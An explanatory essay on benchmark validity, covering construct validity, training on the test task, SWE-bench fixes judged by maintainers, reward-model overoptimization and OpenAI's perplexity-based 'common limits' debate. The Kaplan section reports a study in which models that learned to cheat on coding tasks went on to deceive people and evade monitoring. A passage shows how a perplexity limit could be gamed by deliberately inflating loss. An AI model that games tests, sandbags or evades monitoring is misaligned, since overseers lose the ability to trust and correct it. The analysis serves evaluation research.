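In the early 1950s, a committee of American psychologists tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) how to investigate a test of an attribute that has no agreed measure.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly. Anxiety better explains the test's full set of correlations. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which would be surprising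 if the test measured ambition.

Psychologists now call the expected correlations *convergent* evidence and the expected lack of correlation *discriminant* evidence. Researchers need a theory of the construct to know which correlations to expect. Cronbach and Meehl called this theory a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so researchers learn what anxiety is by finding more of the laws that involve it.

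A failed prediction doesn't show where the error is. If two anxiety tests barely correlate, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory. People with different theories will also interpret the same result differently. If one researcher counts only physical attacks as aggression and another includes hidden hostility, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a test measures aggression.

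Correlations can sometimes put rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variance that two measures share. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent (0.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on laboratory problems that require creativity, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively put the lower limit on creativity's share at 36 percent (0.60²), so creativity would account for between 36 and 84 percent.

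The lower limit fails if the test and the laboratory problems share something other than creativity, such as a need for patience. The percentage also describes how scores vary within a group, not the distance between the test and creativity, so a flaw that added ten points to everyone's score wouldn't change it.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that AI researchers should draw up a nomological network before they write a benchmark. For reasoning, the paper starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for their definition of AGI. Researchers would first build a test for each narrow reasoning task, such as continuing a sequence, and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check across many models whether that score correlates with working memory,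 as the theory predicts, and not with emotional intelligence.

Some studies suggest that language models can reason very well despite having very poor working memory, which doesn't fit the theory of human abilities. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is sensible for now, but if researchers always adjusted their benchmarks until the scores matched the human pattern, they could never discover that abilities are organized differently in AI models. Freiesleben accepts that the network of abilities in models may eventually differ from the human one. The reason for starting with the human theory is that people who read that a model can "reason" will take the word in its human sense.

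The approach is easier to apply to AI than to people, because a model can take any number of tests. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity this way, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Validating a claim instead of a test

In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick proposed that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, and Michael Kane later refined the idea. On this *inferential account*, an evaluator asks whether the evidence and assumptions behind a particular claim are good enough to support it.

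Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a reasoning test, and a company is considering using the model to fill in customers' tax forms. To claim that the model would get about 90 percent of similar questions right, the company needs a good sample of questions. To claim that the model can fill in tax forms, it needs evidence that scores on the test predict success with the forms. Whether to let the model work unsupervised also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The company might have excellent evidence for the claim about similar questions and none for the decision about supervision, so whether the test is valid depends on which claim or decision it is used to support.

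Freiesleben objects that the inferential account gives researchers little help in defining a word like "reasoning". Borsboom's causal account says more about what a construct is, but it requires the capability to exist inside the model and cause the scores, which Freiesleben considers hard to defend for language models. Freiesleben's objection matters less for narrow claims, because the company can check a sample of completed tax forms without a theory of reasoning. For claims about reasoning itself, Kane agrees that researchers typically need a nomological network, so the two approaches can be used together.

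### A test on 4,395 language models

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) looked for convergent and discriminant patterns in the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 sets of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. One set tests whether a model can recognize sarcasm, and another tests whether it can name the shape that a piece of code would draw.

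Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Psychologists often infer a general ability from such correlations in people, but in language models they might only reflect size, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. After Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the average correlation fell to 0.48.

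Kearns then compared three ways of inferring capabilities from the scores. A *latent factor model*, the standard method in psychology, explains each score by a few unobserved abilities and an error, and ignores size. An *observational scaling law*, a method from computer science, compresses the scores into a few components and predicts other scores from them, but it has no term for the peculiarities of a single test. Kearns's own *structured capabilities model* includes both size and error:

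capability = *w* × log(size) + a remainder,

score = sum of (loading × capability) + error.

Here *w* is how strongly size affects a capability, and a loading is how strongly a capability affects scores on a set of questions. The scores are first transformed on the assumption that capability and success have an S-shaped relationship.

To compare predictions, Kearns left out one set of questions at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80 percent of results on the left-out set to predict the strongest 20 percent.

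| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model did better than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 question sets, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637). About 70 percent of its advantage came from a single set.

The comparison with the latent factor model is harder to interpret. The ordinary version of that model found one dominant factor, which explained 72 percent of the variance that the sets of questions shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a dominant factor, but the change to an S-shaped curve seems to have removed that factor, because a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same split (41,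 37 and 14 percent). The three new factors also still correlate with size.

Kearns interpreted the factors only after finding them. The largest seems to involve counting and simple parsing, while another involves keeping track of several steps. These are reasonable hypotheses, but as Kearns acknowledges, testing them would require a study that specified the capabilities in advance. The questions were also all multiple choice, so the results can't separate the capabilities from skill with that format.

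### When tests share a defect

Kearns suggests that combining many benchmarks should improve an estimate of mathematical reasoning even if each has faults. This works for faults that differ between benchmarks but not for faults they share.

Suppose two tests each give a score that is the sum of the target, a defect both tests share, and an error specific to that test, all independent of one another. The table shows two cases.

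| | Mostly target | Mostly defect |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the target | 3 | 1 |
| Variance from the shared defect | 1 | 3 |
| Variance from each test's own error | 1 | 1 |
| **Correlation between the tests** | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| **Correlation of each test with the target** | **0.77** | **0.45** |

An evaluator who sees only the two sets of scores finds a correlation of 0.80 in both cases and can't tell the cases apart. Adding more tests with the same defect wouldn't help, because in the second case even the average of a thousand such tests would correlate only about 0.5 with the target.

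Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a shared defect of this kind in language benchmarks. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, allowing for the amount of computing used in training. On two benchmarks, ARC Challenge (grade-school questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) and HellaSwag (common sense), the newer models were no better than the older ones. In the standard version of both, the tester calculates which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, listing the options and asking the model to pick one, the newer models were clearly ahead, by roughly as much as on MMLU, which is also multiple choice.

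Agreement between benchmarks is stronger evidence when they have different formats, graders and sources of questions, because they are then less likely to share a defect. For example, multiple-choice results alone on three benchmarks suggested that newer models were better at using the same amount of computing, but much of that agreement came from the models' skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

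### Order and level

A new version of a test can show which features of a score are stable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's test photographs. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labeling instructions, and then tested more than 60 image-recognition models.

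| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than the sampling error of about 1 point, but the order hardly changed. A simple formula described the relationship well:

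new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

The expected score on the new test is 57.5 percent for a model that scored 70 percent on the original, and 68.6 percent for a model that scored 80 percent.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.11 extra points on the new one. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the original photographs, which they had been using for almost a decade, improvements on the old test should have brought smaller improvements on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the photographs they had collected, the accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. The level of the scores therefore depended heavily on small decisions about which photographs to include.

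The models' stable order on the new test is good evidence that ImageNet ranked them reliably. It's much weaker evidence that the ranking was valid for vision in general, because the new test used the same categories and the same kind of photograph.

### Compass or certificate

Koyejo uses this result in *Compass and certificate* to explain why researchers and policymakers often disagree about benchmarks. Someone who uses a benchmark as a *compass* wants to know which of two models is better. Someone who uses it as a *certificate* wants to know whether a model is good enough for a given purpose. ImageNet worked as a compass even though its scores dropped by more than 11 points on slightly harder photographs, but a drop like that could be disastrous for a certificate.

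Interviews with people who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, are consistent with the distinction. All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. Academics generally considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, but people making product or policy decisions often found them inadequate.

The consequences of trusting a bad proxy depend on its use. A developer who uses one to guide training may waste a training run. If a company or regulator uses one to approve a system, an unfit system may reach people who had no part in testing it. A company can reduce this risk by running a pilot first, but a regulator often has to rely on evidence that exists before a system is in use. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks as one way to judge whether a model has capabilities that pose a systemic risk.

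Even a perfect ranking can't certify a model, because the best model on the list may still be unfit for the work. Koyejo also warns that a benchmark needs evidence before anyone relies on it as a compass. The ImageNet result shows that a ranking can hold on a harder set of questions, but not that it will hold when questions leak or when developers prepare for the test to different degrees.

### How preparation distorts rankings

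Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by pointing out, with Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo, that models ranked in the same order on ImageNet and on other image-recognition tests, so progress on one benchmark usually meant wider progress. This argument is weaker for language models because their developers train them on different and often secret data.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call one source of the problem *training on the test task*. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the training data, or choose the data that leads to the best benchmark scores. The developer can do this without using test questions, so it isn't cheating, and the researchers consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. But it can make a model score higher than another that would do just as well with the same preparation.

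Among 56 models, the newer ones led the older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, for a given amount of computing. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant.

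*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before any extra training, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so they ranked about 76 percent of model pairs in the same order. After the models received the same training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88 percent of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

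The discriminant evidence improved as well. Before the training, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed less with each other (0.55) than with common-sense benchmarks (0.64), the opposite of what we would expect if they measured mathematical ability. Afterward, they agreed more with each other (0.84) than with the common-sense benchmarks (0.72). The comparison includes only two mathematics benchmarks, so it is one example and not a general result.

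Part of the high agreement may be due to the choice of models, which ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, because almost any benchmark would put the largest ahead of the smallest. The method also requires training every model, and outsiders usually can't train the leading closed models on equal terms.

Equal preparation also changes the target, because it measures what a model could do after more training, while many users want to know what it can do today. Zhang and colleagues recommend their method for people who plan to adapt a model to a task, and agree that ordinary testing is still useful for judging ready-to-use models. For example, a school choosing a mathematics tutor has good reason to prefer the model that is already better at mathematics, even if another model could catch up with training.

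### Comparing scores with usable work

A *criterion* is a second measure that evaluators consider closer to the target, such as whether a software project's maintainers would use an AI model's code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares this criterion with scores on SWE-bench Verified. In that benchmark, AI agents try to fix 500 real problems in open-source software, and automated tests check whether each fix works.

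METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the problems, without being told who or what had written them. The fixes came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted.

They accepted only 68 percent of those human fixes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, a model with 34 percent of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' benchmark scores and their acceptance rates from about 35 percentage points to about 24. Some rejected fixes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem even though they had passed the tests.

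This was an improvement on an earlier comparison in which METR's own staff had reviewed one model's work on 18 harder tasks. METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Human programmers usually revise their work after a review, whereas the agents had one attempt, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The study gives only weak evidence on whether the gap was growing. Acceptance rates seemed to improve more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

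Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this by having maintainers review 31 fixes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of the problems, so in this sample the tests were mostly too lenient.

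### The same lead on different scales

The Remote Labor Index uses a broader criterion. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

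The two models scored 174 and 169 on Epoch AI's index. The higher-scoring model had about twice as many successful projects, a difference of about 20 percentage points. On WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a five-point lead on the index corresponds to a much smaller difference. A lead on the index therefore doesn't convert to a lead on other measures at a fixed rate.

The rate at which freelance results rise with the index also changes along the scale. GPT-5, one of the leading models in October 2025, scored 150 on the index. Between then and GPT-6 Astra, the leading index score rose by about 19 points, and the best result on freelance projects rose by about as many percentage points. Over the next five index points, the best freelance result rose by about 20 more percentage points. This comparison is rough, because the best agent in 2025 may not have used GPT-5, but it shows that a straight-line forecast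 could have been badly wrong.

An S-shaped curve might fit the results better, since success would rise slowly at first and then faster. But researchers would have to estimate the curve from results on the freelance projects themselves. Without those results, nobody could have predicted from scores of 174 and 169 that one model would succeed about twice as often as the other.

The two models rank in the same order on both scales, which is some evidence that the index tracks the ability to do paid work. Claude Opus 5.5 also fits, since it ties with GPT-6 Astra on the index and both completed about 21 percent of the projects. Three models are too few to show how often the two rankings would agree.

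### Why a criterion is also a proxy

The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human fixes, even though their own projects had already accepted all of them, so their judgment is an imperfect measure of good code. The disagreement was mostly about details. On average, the maintainers rated the human fixes about 90 percent of the way to acceptable. But anyone who treated a single maintainer's decision as the truth would have counted many usable fixes as failures.

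Freelance projects are also only one part of paid work, and a client's satisfaction with a finished project doesn't show how well an agent would do in a permanent job. An evaluator could look for a better criterion, such as how much the work earns over several years, but earnings would depend on things like luck and marketing. Cronbach and Meehl quote an earlier writer who called this search for an ever more ultimate standard "infinite frustration".

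Sometimes the criterion is no better than the test. In one of their examples, a psychologist tries to measure rigidity by whether patients count the dots in a drawing, and checks the results against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist turns out to have rated one patient as rigid partly because the man had straightened a blotter on the desk. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so a disagreement between the test and the ratings doesn't show that the test is wrong.

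A test can replace the criterion that first supported it. Psychologists originally valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its results tended to match teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for another explanation for the complaints. Cronbach and Meehl think this reversal is legitimate when the test, besides agreeing with the original criterion, gives more consistent results and fits better with everything else researchers know.

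A criterion is most useful when people have a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on the proxy. Maintainers' decisions to accept or reject code meet this condition because they determine what goes into a project's software. They are good evidence about whether code is usable, though not about a model's intelligence.

### What happens when people optimize the proxy

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. The general version of this idea, *Goodhart's law*, is that a measure often becomes less informative once people start optimizing for it. Evidence that a proxy tracked its target before people optimized for it may no longer apply.

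Choosing whatever scores highest is enough to weaken the relationship between a proxy and its target. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the target and an independent error, and the target and error follow the same bell curve. The proxy then has a correlation of about 0.7 with the target. But if someone picks an answer because its proxy score is 2 units above average, on average only 1 of those units comes from the target and the other comes from error. The answer is still expected to be better than average here, but the result can be worse if a system finds ways to raise the error while lowering the target.

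Researchers usually can't check directly whether a proxy tracks its target, because they can't measure the target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton got around this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using *reward models*, which predict how much people will like an AI model's answers. One large reward model stood in for human opinion, so its scores were the target by definition. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its outputs to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the large model.

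The proxy's score kept rising. The target's score rose at first, but then leveled off and often fell. When the researchers optimized by generating many answers and keeping the proxy's favorite, this formula fit the target's score well:

target score = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *d* measures how far the optimization has moved the answers from the original model's, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the target's score is 0.9 at *d* = 1, 1.6 at *d* = 2 and 2.1 at *d* = 3. It peaks at 2.5 at *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. Someone who stopped checking at *d* = 3 would have seen both scores rise at every check.

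A later experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shows how optimization can change what a benchmark score means. They took models from before November 2023 and trained copies on examples similar to the questions in MMLU or GSM8K. The copies scored about 9 percentage points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than models that had the same original training compute but not this extra training. When the researchers trained both groups further on such examples, the difference almost disappeared. Someone who had used the models without extra training to learn what an MMLU score implies would have misjudged the copies.

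Whether a higher score is misleading depends on what else improved. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction from research on coaching pupils for intelligence tests. A higher score reflects a real improvement if the coaching also helps pupils with their schoolwork, but it is a worse measure of their ability if the coaching only helps them take the test. The 600,000 mathematics examples may well have made the models better at mathematics. The newer models' lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag looks much more like skill at taking tests, because it appeared only in the multiple-choice versions.

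To tell the two apart, evaluators need a criterion that developers haven't optimized for, and they have to repeat the comparison as models change. Criteria can change too. METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift considerably as AI agents write and review more of the code, so the same acceptance rate could mean something different a few years later.

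## Perplexity as a proposed measure of intelligence

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring intelligence without tasks, using *perplexity*, which measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen before. He wants AI developers to compare models by perplexity and to base shared safety standards on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow AI development together, but as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out, his call left open how to measure the speed of development.

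### How log-perplexity works

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. An evaluator looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. The average is the *log-perplexity*, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss or simply loss. Suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity is

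(−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 − ln 0.8) / 3 = (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) / 3 ≈ 0.77.

Perplexity itself is e^0.77, or about 2.15, which means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a model that was always certain and always right would have a log-perplexity of 0.

Developers calculate this for the *base model*, which has been through only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, where it learns to predict a very large amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterward and teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

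### From prediction to intelligence

Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. A good code gives likely continuations short labels, and Claude Shannon showed that a token with probability *p* needs about −log₂ *p* bits. The three tokens above need 1, 2 and 0.3 bits, for a total of 3.3. A model that considered 100,000 tokens equally likely would need about 50 bits for them. Log-perplexity is therefore the size of the compressed text per token, in different units. It doesn't count the size of the model, which is also needed to decompress the text.

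Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes similar reasoning by the GPT-4.5 team. A model can predict unfamiliar text well only if it has discovered some structure in its training text. For example, a model that has learned how compound interest works can fill in a table it has never seen, while one that has only memorized other tables can't. The team also drew on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that favors the shortest programs that reproduce the data. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence also favors simplicity.

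This is a good argument that predicting all text very well would require a lot of knowledge and reasoning, but a weaker one for measuring them by average loss, because every token counts equally. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 1 to 90 percent. Its log-perplexity falls by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. Predicting line breaks in code slightly better could have the same effect.

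A model with lower perplexity can also give more wrong answers, as KIberblick notes, citing work by Google DeepMind researchers. Suppose two models each answer two questions by choosing the most likely token. Model X gives each correct token a probability of 51 percent, so it gets both questions right, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. Model Y gives the first correct token 99 percent and the second 45 percent, with the other 55 percent on a wrong answer. Y gets the second question wrong, but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.40.

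### What OpenAI published and proposed

Pachocki's post gave the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of the models' training. KIberblick lists the main values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
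| Recent models | below 0.8 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

After OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to old problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) adds that Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

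Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. The post therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Developers would then set the next limit.

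The case for perplexity over ordinary benchmarks is that models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, while perplexity has been the same measure for years. In Pachocki's view, it has also reliably announced new abilities. Four weaknesses appear in the post as well, according to KIberblick:

- Each company measures perplexity on its own data, so the values aren't directly comparable.
- A value doesn't identify the tasks a model can do.
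- Step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, and near that floor a small improvement might correspond to a large advance.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as hoping that the field would agree to common limits. He also suggested that discussing perplexity could help companies establish the safety standards they had agreed to under the White House Accords.

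### A sharp bend in the curve

The published log-perplexity values fell slowly for three years and then quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these values. They fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer less than five months at the later rate and almost three years at the earlier one.

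The bend could be partly an artifact. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledges using a small amount of held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that it is one.

Even if the recent speed-up is real, it may be a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, in about March 2026, released a model that combined two years of research. If so, the recent rate shouldn't last. Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR observed a similar change at Anthropic, whose models' loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR found this change less clear, perhaps because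 Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own has a matching bend in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model that makes better use of thousands of tokens of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks with almost the same base model. The indexes allow such reasoning, whereas log-perplexity depends on one token at a time. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better reasoning before 2026 and more from better base models afterward, a capability index could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a possible explanation in a research note that had less review than its reports.

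### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model's loss is far lower, and its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that because Anthropic measured loss on its own data, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights.

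Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures behind this objection, which compare OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

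The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while log-perplexity barely changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same log-perplexity, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. A log-perplexity limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

This result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of index. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, and its December 2025 table lists GPT-4.5 at 137. Epoch AI also found that after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the leading score rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning training.

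GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on both measures, so perplexity may rank models correctly when their post-training is similar. Pachocki could also reply that perplexity is meant to measure the intelligence of the base model, which later training draws out. That is a coherent thing to measure, but the proposed limits are supposed to control what finished systems can do, and there is a large gap between that and what perplexity measures.

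Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a limit on perplexity. They usually try to make a model look better on a benchmark than it is, but under such a limit they would want it to look worse. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarizes the objection, changes to the training method could raise the loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model.

A developer could raise a model's perplexity simply by multiplying all of its probabilities by 0.95 and spreading the remaining 5 percent evenly over the whole vocabulary. The most likely token would stay the same, so a model that always chose it would give the same answers as before. But the log-perplexity would rise by about −ln 0.95, or 0.05. A model at 0.70 would appear to be at 0.75, most of the way back to the model with the mathematical results. An auditor with access to the model would notice this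 crude trick, but might not notice if a developer left certain kinds of code out of pretraining and added them after the measurement.

Commentators disagree about how easily developers could manipulate perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, considers a base model's perplexity harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberately sabotaging performance on a known dataset would be trivial. In a reply, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter, and prefers limits on computing power.

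The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. The study supports the claim that flawed environments are dangerous. How far a limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning is a matter of prediction, and they already have strong commercial reasons to use as much of it as they can.

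Kaplan would rather track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. The measures Kaplan prefers are also proxies. A capability index covers reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't, but its unit is arbitrary, so an index limit of 180 would mean no more by itself than a loss limit of 0.70.

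### A clear unit with an unclear meaning

Unlike intelligence, log-perplexity has a definite unit, and the ratio of two values is meaningful if both use the same text and tokens. On OpenAI's code, the model at 0.76 needs 23 percent fewer bits than GPT-3.5 at 0.99. But the value depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, so that the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.72.

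The problem arises in practice because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim points out that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for tokens wasn't hard. They are right that the adjustment isn't hard. If the passage has 5,000 characters, dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models 0.18. OpenAI's own curve may need the same correction. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the curve doesn't account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

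No formula can adjust for the choice of text in the same way. OpenAI's dataset consists of code, and Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers adjust. A model trained on more code would probably get a lower loss on this dataset, even if it was no better at law or medicine. Some of the fall in loss since GPT-3.5 may therefore come from training on more code. Measuring the same models on several kinds of text would show how much.

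Even on one fixed text, equal falls in loss need not mean equal gains in ability. Ability has no agreed unit, and the published values give little reason to expect the two to change in proportion. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so loss has a floor above zero, and that floor is unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code removes 38 percent of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but 13 percent if it is 0.30.

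METR's time horizon shows that equal steps on a familiar scale can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to convert human working time into difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian could measure this because the models had attempted the tasks. Log-perplexity has no accompanying set of tasks, so researchers would have to supply one before they could make a similar conversion.

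### Why a limit needs more than a ranking

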